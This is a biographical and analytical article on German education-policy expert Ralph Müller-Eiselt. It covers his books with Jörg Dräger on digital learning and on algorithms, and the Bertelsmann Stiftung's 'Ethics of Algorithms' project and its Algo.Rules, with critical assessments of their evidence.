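# Ralph Müller-Eiselt: career and work on digital education and the ethics of algorithms

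## Early career and the 2015 book on digital learning

Ralph Müller-Eiselt (born 1982) is a German policy expert on education and digital technology. He spent thirteen years at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, one of Germany's large private foundations, and since late 2023 has run the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung, an association of foundations that works on the digital transformation of schools. Outside those circles, people know him mainly for two books he wrote with Jörg Dräger, one on digital learning (2015) and one on algorithms and society (2019).

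### The foundation and the company

Reinhard Mohn, who rebuilt the publisher Bertelsmann after the Second World War, founded the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977. The foundation is based in Gütersloh, Westphalia, and works on education, health, Europe, democracy, the economy and digitalisation. It develops and runs its own projects, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, whereas many foundations mainly give money to others.

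The Bertelsmann Stiftung is one of four foundations that indirectly hold 80.9 percent of the capital in Bertelsmann, the company whose name it shares, according to the company's *Shareholder Structure*. The Mohn family holds the other 19.1 percent. But a separate body, the Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG), controls all the votes at the general meeting. Three family members and three outsiders sit on the BVG's steering committee. Bertelsmann listed Brigitte Mohn, who has chaired the foundation's board since August 2025, among the six when Christoph Mohn took over as the family's speaker there. The company also has a direct business interest in the subject of Müller-Eiselt's first book, since education is one of its three core fields of business, along with media and services.

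### Posts up to 2016

Müller-Eiselt's early jobs were all in higher education and its administration. When the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung (2023) announced his appointment, it listed the executive board of Leuphana University Lüneburg and the science ministry of Lower Saxony as earlier employers. A profile on one of the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project sites, reframe[Tech]'s *Ralph Müller-Eiselt*, adds the Stifterverband, an association through which German companies and foundations support science. Neither text dates these jobs or names a degree or the university where he studied.

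Müller-Eiselt joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2010 as assistant to its executive board. He later became a senior expert and was promoted from that role to programme director in 2019. By the mid-2010s he was focusing on digital education. He blogged about it and tweeted as "@bildungsmann", roughly "education man".

Müller-Eiselt's co-author, Jörg Dräger, was fourteen years older and came to the foundation from politics. According to the author note in their book *Humboldt gegen Orwell* (2015), Dräger became Hamburg's science minister at 33 and pushed through tuition fees there. When the book appeared, he had been on the foundation's executive board since 2008, and Müller-Eiselt was a member of staff.

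Dräger and Müller-Eiselt had already written together about universities. In November 2014 the CHE, a higher-education think tank that gets much of its money from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, published nine theses by Dräger, Friedrich and Müller-Eiselt (2014) in *Digital wird normal* ("Digital becomes normal"). The second thesis argues that student numbers, costs and the variety of students are the major problems of higher education, and that they therefore push it towards digital teaching. The later book made a similar argument and extended it to schools and hiring.

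### One lesson for thirty pupils

In *Die digitale Bildungsrevolution* ("The Digital Education Revolution"), Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2015) start with a class where every pupil is taught at the same pace. A mathematics teacher who repeats fractions until everybody understands them wastes the quicker pupils' time. If the teacher moves on, the slower ones fall behind and seldom catch up. Parents with money then pay for a private tutor. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt argue that this is one reason why success at school in Germany depends mostly on the parents' money, ambition and education, and much less on the child's ability. They write as "we" throughout the foreword and neither claims a chapter individually, so the argument has to be attributed to both.

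They see two remedies, access and personalisation. Their example of access is a course on artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig of Stanford University put online for free in 2011, an early MOOC ("massive open online course"). More than 160,000 people from 190 countries enrolled and 23,000 passed the final examination. None of the 248 with the top mark was a Stanford student, and the best from Stanford came 413th. They perhaps make too much of that ranking, since one would expect outsiders to take most of the top places when they far outnumber Stanford students. They are more careful about the social effect, writing that free lectures from elite universities are too demanding for most people and will not change society by themselves.

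The second remedy is therefore personalised learning, in which software adapts material, pace or route to each learner. The book's first detailed example is bettermarks, a mathematics program from Berlin. It first tests what a pupil can already do, then picks suitable exercises from more than 100,000. It checks every step of a calculation. When a pupil makes a mistake, it offers a hint, then another, then a series of exercises on the point that went wrong.

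Max, a pupil using the maths program bettermarks, has to add 2/7 and 11/14. The correct answer is 15/14, but he types 13/21 because he has added the numerators and then the denominators. The program's first hint is to find a common denominator instead. He is still unsure and asks for another hint, which reminds him that fractions with the same denominator can share one fraction bar. His classmate Paula finishes long before him and goes on to harder problems. The software deals with individual errors like Max's. Before the lesson, their teacher looks through everybody's homework on screen, sees that many pupils had trouble reducing fractions, and goes over it again with the whole class. About 200 German schools used bettermarks in 2015, and Uruguay's government had decided to bring it into all its public schools.

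Other systems in the book collect far more data. Using the American start-up Knewton as their model, the authors describe software that records every click, keystroke, and right or wrong answer, as well as every page a pupil opens or abandons. Algorithms use these data to put together a package of lessons and adjust it, if necessary, by the minute. The program can eventually predict how likely the pupil is to answer a question correctly and what their final grade in the course will be.

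### A school in Brooklyn and a university in Tennessee

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's fullest school example is the David A. Boody School in Brooklyn, where 80 percent of pupils receive a free lunch because their families are poor. They describe how the school teaches mathematics under a scheme called New Classrooms. About ninety children work in one room that takes up a whole floor. Some watch videos, others use learning software, and others work in groups or talk with a teacher. At the end of the day, every pupil takes a short online test. Overnight, a central computer in Manhattan works out who needs to go over something again and which method would suit that pupil best. In the morning, large monitors on the walls show each child the plan for the day.

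Before the scheme, the school's sixth-graders scored just below the average of comparable schools. Afterwards, according to the book, New Classrooms pupils learned almost one and a half times as much in a year as the national average. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first measures attainment against similar schools and the second measures progress against the whole country. The book also doesn't mention a control group. The school changed the room, the grouping of pupils and the teachers' job at the same time, so even if the gain was real, it is unclear how much of it came from the overnight calculation.

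Their university case has a similar gap. Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, with about 10,000 students, used a program called Degree Compass to recommend courses, much as Amazon recommends books. The program compared a student's record with those of earlier students, using more than 500,000 data points, and took account of degree rules and the student's part-time job. It estimated the student's chance of passing each course and likely grade. Of the students who followed its advice, 90 percent passed their exams.

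Dräger and Müller-Eiselt do not compare the 90 percent pass rate with the rate for students who ignored the advice or the rate before the software was introduced. A program that recommends courses a student will probably pass can also produce a high pass rate by steering students away from hard courses. That may still help a first-generation student who is about to drop out, which is the case Dräger and Müller-Eiselt care about, but this improvement in guidance does not show that students learn more.

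### What they feared and what they asked for

The title of the *Zeit* article sets Humboldt against Orwell, and the authors take both seriously. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer, wanted education for all as the basis of a self-determined life. George Orwell stands for the "transparent learner", whose online traces never disappear and whose path through education depends on algorithms. The authors write that such a person becomes an object of probabilities. They devote a chapter to this problem and call for a legal framework that leaves people in control of their data.

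They also concede that digital learning would increase inequality rather than reduce it if young people from homes with little education used their devices badly, or if somebody misused the data. They expect empathy, trust and morality to continue to come mostly from people, not software.

This is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the rest of the book. One chapter promotes forecasts of a pupil's final grade and another warns about them, though the same database makes both the benefit and the danger possible. The authors propose regulation, which makes sense for theft or resale of data but helps less when a correct forecast discourages a pupil or a teacher from trying.

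Their demands on the state were concrete:

- wireless internet in all schools instead of bans on mobile phones, at a cost of several hundred million euros a year;
- training for entire teaching staffs, since courses for single teachers were not enough;
- a modern copyright law and clear rules on liability, so that schools could use digital material without legal worry;
- online lectures that count towards a professor's teaching load, and MOOCs that universities recognise as ordinary courses;
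- competitions for free teaching materials, together with support programmes or venture-capital funds for education start-ups.

They justified all this with fair participation (*Teilhabe*), everyone's real chance to take part in education, work and public life.

In the updated edition of 2018, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wrote that the debate had moved a long way, with ministers, teachers' associations and the press now arguing about how to have digital education rather than whether to have it. Practice had changed less. The number of German schools using bettermarks had doubled to about 400, but German schools still lagged far behind other countries in their use of computers.

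### Reviewers

The publisher quoted a line from the *Münchner Merkur*, a Munich daily, saying that there had not been a more urgent or better researched book on education for a long time. Educationists were much more critical.

In *Rezension*, a review from the University of Vienna, Christian Swertz (2017) opens by remarking that an employee of the Bertelsmann Stiftung has published a book with his boss, and that this really says everything. That is an overstatement, but his later arguments are better. He writes that software that diagnoses errors works only for narrow, standardised content and has failed everywhere else for decades. The objection has some force, since Bettermarks and New Classrooms both teach mathematics. He also regards the Knewton system as old "programmed instruction" under a new name. He disputes the word "individual" and calls the approach optimisation, because the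 pupils take different routes to a goal that somebody else has fixed without asking them.

Swertz also finds a contradiction in the book, because the authors warn of spurious correlations towards the end, yet base many of their proposals on them. He seems to be right, at least about Degree Compass and about another of their examples, a computer game that picks job applicants after twenty minutes of play. Swertz does not reject algorithms in teaching as such, and thinks learning analytics can help if people with pedagogical aims design it. But he sees a political agenda behind the book, as does Fridtjof Küchemann in his 2015 review in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

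Ten years after the book's publication, the teacher Burkard Chwalek assessed it in *Zehn Jahre „Digitale Bildungsrevolution“* (2025), published by bildung-wissen.eu. His main complaint is that the authors never define *Bildung*, the German idea of education as forming a person who can judge for himself. He argues that this reduces education to gathering facts in small portions, with the teacher as a mere coach and the pupil alone at a screen. The picture of the lone pupil fits Knewton better than Brooklyn, where pupils also worked in groups and the authors wanted teachers to have more time for conversation.

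Chwalek also points out that only about a seventh of those who enrolled in Thrun's course passed it, and asks what people would say of a school where 85 percent left without a certificate. The comparison is unfair to the course, since anyone could enrol out of curiosity and drop out without consequence. But it does count against the authors' larger hope, because a school must also teach students who would rather leave.

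Chwalek's other evidence is weaker. Attainment in Germany has fallen, educational inequality has grown, and former models such as Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia are turning back from screens. He calls the reversal in those countries a strong indication but not proof. The inference is even weaker for Germany, because its schools adopted so little of what the book proposed. He blames the growth in inequality on the digital divide, the gap between pupils in access to technology and in the skill to use it. The book's foreword describes nearly the same outcome as its worst case.

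### The thesis and the evidence

Hechler, Beer and Pasternack (2025), in *Digitalisierung vor Corona*, look back on MOOCs as a hype that American providers fed with enormous promises. Two US trade publications alone ran more than a hundred pieces on them between 2011 and 2013. Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a German expert forum on universities, had already concluded in *The Digital Turn* that digital change in teaching had been less a revolution than an evolution. Dräger sat in the forum's steering group for the CHE, according to its *Den Wandel weiterdenken* (2016).

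Personalised learning, the more important half of the thesis, is harder to judge. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt admitted in 2015 that there were few empirical findings and hardly any long-term studies, and they kept that sentence in the foreword three years later. "Revolution" was a bold word given so little evidence. In a later chapter, which Schiefner-Rohs (2020) discusses, they again argue that technology in school makes individual teaching possible and gives teachers more time.

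Six years after the book appeared, Brühlmann (2021) reviewed a volume with reports from Swiss pioneer schools and still found it impossible to properly assess the effect of ambitious personalised learning, because the research was inconsistent and had many gaps. Several contributors to the volume wanted platforms on which teachers and pupils work as teams, and warned against software that merely administers each child's separate path. Brühlmann wrote before chatbots reached the classroom, so the judgement applies to learning platforms and exercise programs, not to tutors built on language models. The review neither confirms nor refutes the central claim about the kind of software Dräger and Müller-Eiselt had seen on their travels.

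### Whose interest?

Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt, part of the Random House group and so of Bertelsmann, published the book. That ownership alone was bound to raise the question of who gains from digital schools. In 2016 a teachers' union magazine estimated that equipping every German classroom with tablets, whiteboards and projectors would cost more than eight billion euros. GEW Hamburg's *Medien und Schule im Griff der Wirtschaft* (2016) ("Media and school in the grip of business") added that schools would have to replace the devices every two or three years, which could bring the industry around three billion euros a year.

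Foundations also reach schools in gentler ways. In fluter's *Big Business*, a Berlin teacher, under a pseudonym, recalls how two friendly, competent advisers from the Bertelsmann Stiftung coached his overworked school for two years. He and his colleagues were glad of the help. About a dozen schools and the city's education authority took part in the project.

The charge against the Stiftung reached parliament in 2023, when the Left party's group in the Bundestag wrote, in the preamble to a formal question, that the foundation publishes many studies urging rapid digitalisation of education while the Bertelsmann company sells products to match. The group also cited a study by the WZB, a Berlin social-science institute, of 61 foundations with ties to companies, of which only 36 percent published their statutes and 34 percent a regular report. In its reply, *Unternehmensnahe Stiftungen als bildungspolitische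 Akteure*, the government said that such foundations can supply new ideas, which the authorities then examine along with everyone else's. It denied that education was being privatised, said that responsibility lies with the state, and planned no restrictions. The reply did not address the example of Bertelsmann.

The foundation's own position rests on its legal form. The statutes of the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) bind it to exclusively non-profit purposes, and it describes itself as impartial in its annual report. It has also been listed in the federal register of lobbyists since March 2022, according to Lobbyregister's *Bertelsmann Stiftung* (2025). It is still a shareholder in the company, however, and a call for venture capital for education start-ups suits a group with an education division. But this overlap of interests does not show that the company commissioned the text, and neither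 the reviewers nor the Left party produced evidence that anyone there had steered it. Some of the authors' proposals, above all stricter rules on learners' data, would probably have made business harder for a seller of learning software.

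## The project "Ethik der Algorithmen" and the Algo.Rules

In 2015 Dräger and Müller-Eiselt had worried about software that predicts a pupil's grades. The Bertelsmann Stiftung extended this concern to the rest of society with its project "Ethik der Algorithmen" ("Ethics of Algorithms"), which it says ran from 2017 to 2022. The project covered algorithmic systems, meaning software that evaluates people or cases by fixed or learned rules and makes or prepares a decision, for instance about a loan or a job interview.

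*When Machines Judge People* (Lischka and Klingel, 2017), a collection of international cases for the project, explains why the foundation thought the subject urgent. Software had been sorting people into categories for years, with no real discussion of whether it was fair or how anyone could explain, check or correct it. Lischka and Klingel suspected that science fiction was partly to blame, because people expected artificial intelligence to resemble HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the systems already in use looked nothing like that.

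In the lecture *Wir und die Algorithmen* ("We and the algorithms"), Müller-Eiselt (2020) listed the project's three tasks: to make the public aware of the subject, to make a debate possible and keep it factual, and to develop and pilot solutions. The overall aim was to help society use algorithms for the common good (*Gemeinwohl*), the benefit of society as a whole rather than of a system's owner or operator.

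### Who led it and who wrote the studies

Müller-Eiselt seems to have led the project directly only in its first two years. In January 2018 he headed the foundation's task force on digital policy, according to an interview extract in Progressive Review's *The hazards of algorithms* (2018). Several of the project's publications list him as "responsible", which in a German imprint means the person accountable for a text, not necessarily its author. He and Konrad Lischka are both listed this way in *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people"), a survey of possible remedies by Krüger and Lischka (2018).

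By May 2019, Carla Hustedt was leading the project and its team had four researchers, according to a profile by DWIH New York, a German centre for research and innovation. Müller-Eiselt had become a programme director that year but remained responsible for the project's publications.

Other people did the project's research. Vieth and Wagner worked out how to estimate an algorithmic system's effect on participation, and Lischka and Stöcker looked at what algorithms do to public debate. Zweig traced where errors enter a system and who is responsible for them. Dreyer and Schulz found that the European data protection regulation would not be sufficient for monitoring such systems. Müller-Eiselt wrote forewords with Dräger and presented the work in talks and interviews.

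### School places in New York

One of those talks, dated 10 December 2017, took its title from Lischka and Klingel's study. In *When Machines Judge People* (2017), Müller-Eiselt said that algorithms in New York decide which high school a child attends and how the city evaluates teachers, including for promotion or dismissal. They also affect which prisoners leave early, where the police patrol and which buildings inspectors check for hazards. He argued that New Yorkers deal with these systems constantly and need to see how they work.

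Müller-Eiselt's main point in the talk was that algorithms scale human decisions. A prejudiced official can harm the people who come to one desk, but a rule in a citywide program, whether prejudiced or good, affects everyone the program assesses. He concluded that people determine whether the technology strengthens or weakens social equality, and he illustrated this with pairs of similar systems.

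One pair of examples concerns software that infers personal characteristics from people's behaviour. Advice software like the Tennessee program in the 2015 book does this to identify students who need support, while some for-profit universities do it to target vulnerable people with advertisements for unsuitable courses. Another pair concerns the allocation of places. New York matches pupils with schools according to their wishes and potential, through a process anyone can look up. France distributed places partly by postcode, a proxy for social status, and kept the criteria secret.

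In the 2020 lecture he added that before New York changed its system, 41 percent of pupils did not get into a school of their choice although places were free, and that afterwards 96 percent did. He did not specify whether "school of choice" meant a pupil's first choice or any school on the pupil's list, and the 96 percent is much less impressive if it meant any school on the list. The French case is also an awkward argument for transparency, because the postcode rule was unfair as well as secret. Publishing it would have let parents object to it, but would not have made it fair.

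Müller-Eiselt did not think good intentions were enough. He warned of one-sided feedback. An employer who rejects somebody because of a low score never finds out whether that person would have done the job well, so a mistaken rejection never appears in the data. He also warned of what he called algorithmic monoculture. If most employers buy the same program, a person it scores badly is shut out of the labour market as a whole.

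### What became of the transparency law

In the talk, Müller-Eiselt cited New York as a place where citizens had successfully demanded a transparency law. The law was much weaker than this suggests. In *Automated Decision System Task Force*, Greyerbiehl (2019) describes how the first draft would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The administration objected that this would conflict with its supplier contracts. The City Council replaced the requirement with a public task force and passed the bill in December 2017, the month of the talk.

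The task force included city officials and outside members. In its November 2019 report, it described its recommendations as advisory (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). It also admitted that it had difficulty balancing transparency against "proprietary and other sensitive types of City information", as quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Much the same objection had defeated the source-code clause two years earlier.

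In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), one critic said the city could have produced the report without a task force. In December the AI Now Institute published *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a shadow report on the review. More than twenty organisations endorsed it, including the American Civil Liberties Union. They wanted a law to make the city's purchase of such systems more transparent, because a supplier's contract can determine in advance what the public will be able to see.

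A city spokesperson defended the result in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, saying that the group had looked at examples from transport, policing, education and emergency management and had reached "overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations. Around the same time, Councillor Peter Koo introduced a bill that would require each department to produce an annual list of the systems it used. This modest demand suggests how little the 2017 law had revealed. New York is still a useful example for Müller-Eiselt's argument, though more as a warning than as the success he presented.

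### What the public knew

To inform the public, its first task, the project needed some idea of what people already knew. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* ("What Germany knows and thinks about algorithms"; Fischer and Petersen, 2018) reports a survey in which the Allensbach polling institute interviewed 1,221 people face to face between 5 and 18 January 2018. Some 72 percent had heard the word "algorithm", but only 10 percent said they knew fairly well how algorithms work. About a third knew that software may pre-select job applicants.

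Eighteen percent of respondents said that decisions based on algorithms bring more opportunities than risks, 36 percent said they bring more risks, and 46 percent were undecided. Fischer and Petersen note that the undecided share in a poll is usually about 10 percent and seldom above 20. Yet 79 percent of respondents preferred human decisions to automated ones, and 73 percent wanted to ban decisions that algorithms make alone. Only 10 percent favoured a complete ban on algorithms.

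In their foreword, Müller-Eiselt and Dräger summed this up as *Unkenntnis* (ignorance), *Unentschlossenheit* (indecision) and *Unbehagen* (unease). Müller-Eiselt was still using the three words on a slide two years later. The first two fit the figures well, but the third may fit less well, given an experiment in the same survey.

The interviewers asked half the sample how strongly algorithms would affect their lives in ten years before spending a few minutes showing them cards with sixteen present-day uses, and asked the other half afterwards. In the first group, 48 percent expected a strong or very strong effect, compared with 61 percent in the second. Fischer and Petersen themselves call most of the attitudes they measured spontaneous reactions, so people's unease may shift as easily as these expectations did.

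*Was Europa über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Grzymek and Puntschuh 2019) extended the questions to the European Union. The polling firm Dalia Research surveyed 10,960 people online in September 2018, according to the foundation's *Knowledge of Algorithms Limited among Europeans* (2019). Forty-eight percent did not know what an algorithm was. But 46 percent saw more advantages than problems in algorithmic decisions and only 20 percent saw more problems, a much more favorable result than the German one. In Poland, 56 percent saw more advantages. Across the EU, 74 percent wanted stricter controls.

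The foundation also noted in *Europeans mostly unfamiliar with how algorithms affect them* that the share of undecided respondents in Germany had fallen from 46 to 36 percent within the year. That comparison is shaky because one survey used personal interviews and asked about opportunities and risks, while the other ran online and asked about advantages and problems.

Allensbach's own follow-up, for which it interviewed 1,090 people between 6 and 20 January 2022, is a better guide to change. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) reports that 81 percent knew the word "algorithm" by then. Among people with the *Abitur* (the university entrance qualification) or a degree, the share who knew little or nothing about algorithms fell from 31 to 17 percent, but among those with the lowest school certificate it fell by only seven points, to 68 percent, according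 to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's English summary. Müller-Eiselt called the growing gap "a real alarm signal". More than 40 percent of respondents still had no view on whether opportunities or risks would prevail. The interviews took place ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so they don't show what Germans think now that many of them use such software themselves.

### Nine rules

The project's best-known proposed solution is the Algo.Rules, a set of voluntary rules for designing algorithmic systems. The foundation issued them in March 2019 with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank. The team had first imagined a code for programmers, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors, but gave this up because so many other people shape a system. In 2020, Müller-Eiselt gave the example of software that assigns patients to hospital beds. It could be designed to fill wards, maximize bills to insurers or provide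 the best care, and he argued that programmers should not choose the goal.

According to Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, work on the rules began with a workshop in May 2018. The team consulted 40 experts over the summer, held another workshop in the autumn and opened an online consultation to the public at the end of the year. It also drew on Filipović, Koska and Paganini's study of professional codes and Rohde's study of existing rules for algorithms. About 400 people had taken part by the launch, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and the count later rose to almost 500.

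The nine rules are:

1. Competence: the people who build, run or choose a system must understand it.
2. Responsibility: a person or organisation must always answer for its effects.
3. Goals and impact: the operator must document and assess both before using it.
4. Security: the operator must test it before and during use.
5. Labelling: people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an algorithm.
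6. Intelligibility: people must be able to understand how it reaches decisions.
7. Manageability: humans must be able to control and change it for as long as it runs.
8. Monitoring: the operator must review its effects regularly.
9. Complaints: those affected must be able to get an explanation and object.

They apply only to systems with a significant effect on people's lives or on society. A spell checker is exempt.

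### Ranking job applicants

*Algo.Rules* (Puntschuh and Fetic, 2020), a practical guide, turns each rule into a checklist for developers and their managers. The German edition, the *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, starts with the system's likely impact: how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether a human checks the result and whether those affected can avoid the system. Software that ranks 1,000 job applicants and passes the top 50 to a recruiter would do badly on this assessment, because 950 people are rejected before anyone reads their applications, and they cannot avoid the system if they want the job.

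Rule 3 then requires the company to write down what the software is for. The obvious goal is to find people who will do the job well, but software that learns from earlier hiring decisions selects people who resemble those the company has already hired. In their foreword to the European survey, Müller-Eiselt and Dräger recall that an Amazon program trained on past records treated being male as a sign of success and screened out women.

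So the company has to check its training data and test the ranking before using it on real applicants. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the test are women and only 5 of them reach the top 50, a woman's chance is 1.25 percent and a man's is 7.5 percent, six times as high. The company must record this and look for the cause. If the software keeps learning, the company must repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

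Rule 3 does not specify how large a difference is acceptable. The rules contain no moral norms, because the foundation wanted them to work in different cultures and to support existing law. Under Rule 8, the company would have to adapt the software if it found a negative effect, but it would largely be up to the company to judge whether there was one.

Applicants can also cheat such software, a problem that falls under rule 4. According to Basic Thinking (2019), Müller-Eiselt told Spiegel Online that some applicants type "Harvard University" into their CVs in white letters. The program reads these words, which are invisible to a recruiter.

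### The trouble with voluntary rules

The obvious objection to the Algo.Rules is that nobody has to follow them. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Rohde's study had found that earlier sets of rules neither called for bans on inappropriate uses nor explained how to put their criteria into practice. The Algo.Rules are better on practice because of the guides, but they offer little on bans beyond rule 7, under which nobody should use a system that humans cannot keep under control.

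The foundation and iRights.Lab answered that the rules were one strategy among many and a basis for enforcing the law, not a replacement for it. The practice guide also gives companies six self-interested reasons to comply: fewer costly mistakes, more effective software, continuous improvement, more attractive products, greater trust among users and an advantage in recruiting developers. These reasons are reasonable, but they are weakest where the people affected most need protection. For example, employers are the customers for software that ranks job applicants, so a rejected applicant cannot put pressure on the vendor by refusing to buy it.

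The foundation conceded part of the objection in *From principles to practice*, admitting that it remained unclear how organisations should implement such rules. It worked with the VDE, a standards body, on a way to measure AI ethics and on a label for AI systems. In December 2020 it published a guide for public authorities, the *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*.

Müller-Eiselt always wanted controls in addition to voluntary rules. In the 2018 interview he called for a risk assessment before use, an evaluation afterwards and the involvement of neutral third parties. In a 2020 lecture he compared the controls he wanted to drug approval, food inspection and air-accident investigation. Their strictness would depend on a system's reach and the harm it could do. He presented the Algo.Rules in that lecture as an example of professional ethics, alongside proposals for public oversight.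 Hustedt also wanted oversight bodies to have more money and legal power.

The known uses of the rules are mostly educational. The Viennese worksheet *Algo.Rules*, from lehrerweb.wien, has pupils read and summarise them after watching the documentary *Coded Bias*. The Futurium, a Berlin museum, introduced them to the public in *How do we get ethics factored into the coding?*. These uses help with the project's first task but fall far short of getting an employer to change its software.

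### From ethics to reframe[Tech]

The foundation closed the project in 2022 and replaced it with "reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good". Its explanation reads in part like an answer to critics of voluntary rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote that society needed "concrete and binding efforts" and had to guard against "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid real change. One of the new project's first aims was a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use, much like the list Koo had proposed in New York. The other half of its programme was to help charities and public bodies use algorithms for social purposes, such as allocating daycare places.

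In 2024, after Müller-Eiselt had left, the team revised its strategy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote that the team had once had to explain why AI mattered, but now had to keep the discussion from revolving only around generative AI. Its new priorities were public digital infrastructure, AI skills in government, a workable application of the EU's AI Act and innovation in social services. The project was still publishing in 2026, and the foundation's *Publikationen* include its reports on how municipalities can use the EU Data Act and on decentralised social media.

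## The 2019 book on algorithms and society

In spring 2019, while the project "Ethik der Algorithmen" was still running, Müller-Eiselt and Jörg Dräger published their second book together, *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen* (Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, 2019). It covers the project's subject for general readers and is the fullest statement of Müller-Eiselt's views on AI. The views are also Dräger's, since the two again write as "we". Four other people worked on the book, including Carla Hustedt and Sarah Fischer from the project. The English edition is *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines* (Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, 2020). DeepL, a translation program the book uses as an example, translated the text, and a copy editor revised the translation.

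The book describes more than 40 uses of software, from diabetes treatment to online dating. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt chose them using Vieth and Wagner's scoring method from the project. Its main criteria are whether a system evaluates people, how much those people depend on the result, how powerful the organisation behind it is and how far the system reaches. A program that helps decide prison sentences scores high, and a car rental company's fleet software scores low.

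### Inconsistent judges and scarce school places

The book's argument starts with human weaknesses. According to reframe[Tech]'s summary, people lose track when they have too much information, decide inconsistently and discriminate without noticing. New York judges, for example, have a few minutes to decide on bail, and the toughest demands it more than twice as often as the most lenient. Software can apply the same rule to every case and take in far more information than a judge could read in that time.

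The opening chapter's best-documented example of a benefit is New York's allocation of high-school places, which Müller-Eiselt also used in his talks. About 80,000 teenagers a year choose twelve schools from more than 400. Alvin Roth, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, designed the matching method. The computer compares the pupils' wishes with the schools' capacities and entry criteria over several provisional rounds before making the final allocation. This prevents one child from holding several offers while another has none.

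The 96 percent that Müller-Eiselt quoted in his 2020 lecture is the share of pupils who got any of the twelve schools on their list. Until 2003 pupils could name only four, and a list three times as long would raise the figure by itself. But Dräger and Müller-Eiselt also report that half the pupils now get their first choice and another third their second. About 83 percent therefore get one of their top two schools, whereas only 59 percent used to get any of their four, so the improvement seems to be real. They add that it has not made the schools equal. Children from poorer homes still tend to end up in underfunded ones, and some richer families hire consultants to draw up the list.

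They are less careful in discussing welfare fraud. In 2009, New York carried out 48,000 investigations by hand and recovered $29 million. In 2014, using software to look for patterns of fraud, it carried out 30,000 investigations and recovered $46.5 million, or about $1,550 per investigation, up from about $600. The book concludes that the number of false accusations also fell. That may be true, but it doesn't give the number for either year.

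### How a good forecast does harm

New York's police software compares past crimes with daily reports and marks squares, 100 to 200 metres across, where it predicts the next theft or burglary. Murders in the city fell by 80 percent in twenty years, though the authors admit that nobody can say how much the software contributed. They worry that police find the most crime in the places where they look for it most.

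Suppose two districts each have 100 minor drug offences a month, and the police patrol the first three times as heavily. They might record 30 offences there and 10 in the second. Software that learns from these records would rate the first district three times as dangerous and send even more patrols there, although both districts have the same number of offences.

The book makes the same point as Müller-Eiselt's 2017 talk, that the outcome depends on people, and illustrates it with a thought experiment about the goals people set for satnavs. A motorway is closed, and traffic will flow only if some cars take a short detour and others a long one. A programmer who wants to save fuel would give the short detour to the cars that use the most fuel, which rewards people with expensive cars. Drawing lots would be fairer but would waste some fuel. There is no technically correct answer, so the authors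 want the public to discuss the choice instead of leaving it to car makers and programmers.

The satnav is a good example of why goals are political, but it is weaker evidence that people control the outcome by choosing the goal. No police chief chose to patrol one district ever more heavily, because that effect comes from the data. The authors seem to recognise this, since they call their chapter on control "Well meant is not well done".

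### Felix's insulin

The book's most hopeful medical case is Felix, a ten-year-old from California with type 1 diabetes. His doctors wanted his parents to measure his blood sugar three times a day for a week so they could calculate an average insulin dose from the 21 readings. His mother, the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming, refused. She recorded his meals, play and listless spells, collected data on his pulse, blood sugar and movement, and within four weeks wrote a program that forecast his insulin needs.

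The program found that Felix's pulse and blood sugar rose more after breakfast on weekdays than at weekends, and most on Tuesdays, although he ate the same things. An average would have hidden this pattern. He had just started at a new preschool and was afraid of it, especially of the mathematics lesson on Tuesdays. With a pump connected to the internet, Ming could give him slightly more insulin on Tuesday mornings and slightly less at weekends. According to Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, this cut the periods of dangerously high blood sugar by almost half, and in six years his parents never had to take him to the emergency room.

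Felix benefits, and other patients may benefit later, since the drug company Eli Lilly has announced an automatic pump. But his case is weak evidence for a treatment, because he is only one child and his mother is a neuroscientist and programmer. The account also includes no figure for low blood sugar, which too large a dose would cause.

Nobody is harmed in Felix's story, but Dräger and Müller-Eiselt see a danger that medical data could lead the health system to give up solidarity, presumably because insurers could charge people according to the illnesses a program predicts for them. Ming wants to overcome the doctors' caution by making them "smarter", not replace them. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want a political answer to the threat to solidarity, in which society decides the purposes for which anyone may use such software.

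### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

COMPAS, a program for American courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to flee before trial or to commit another crime. It uses the answers to 137 questions about age, sex, address, earlier convictions, family circumstances and even telephone service. The company that developed it refuses to publish the formula.

In 2013 a court in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for a crime that, according to Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, usually brings a suspended sentence. The COMPAS program had rated him likely to reoffend, which contributed to the judge's decision. A long sentence can also make such a forecast come true, because a prisoner who comes out with no job and little contact with family and friends is more likely to reoffend. The new offence then appears to confirm the forecast.

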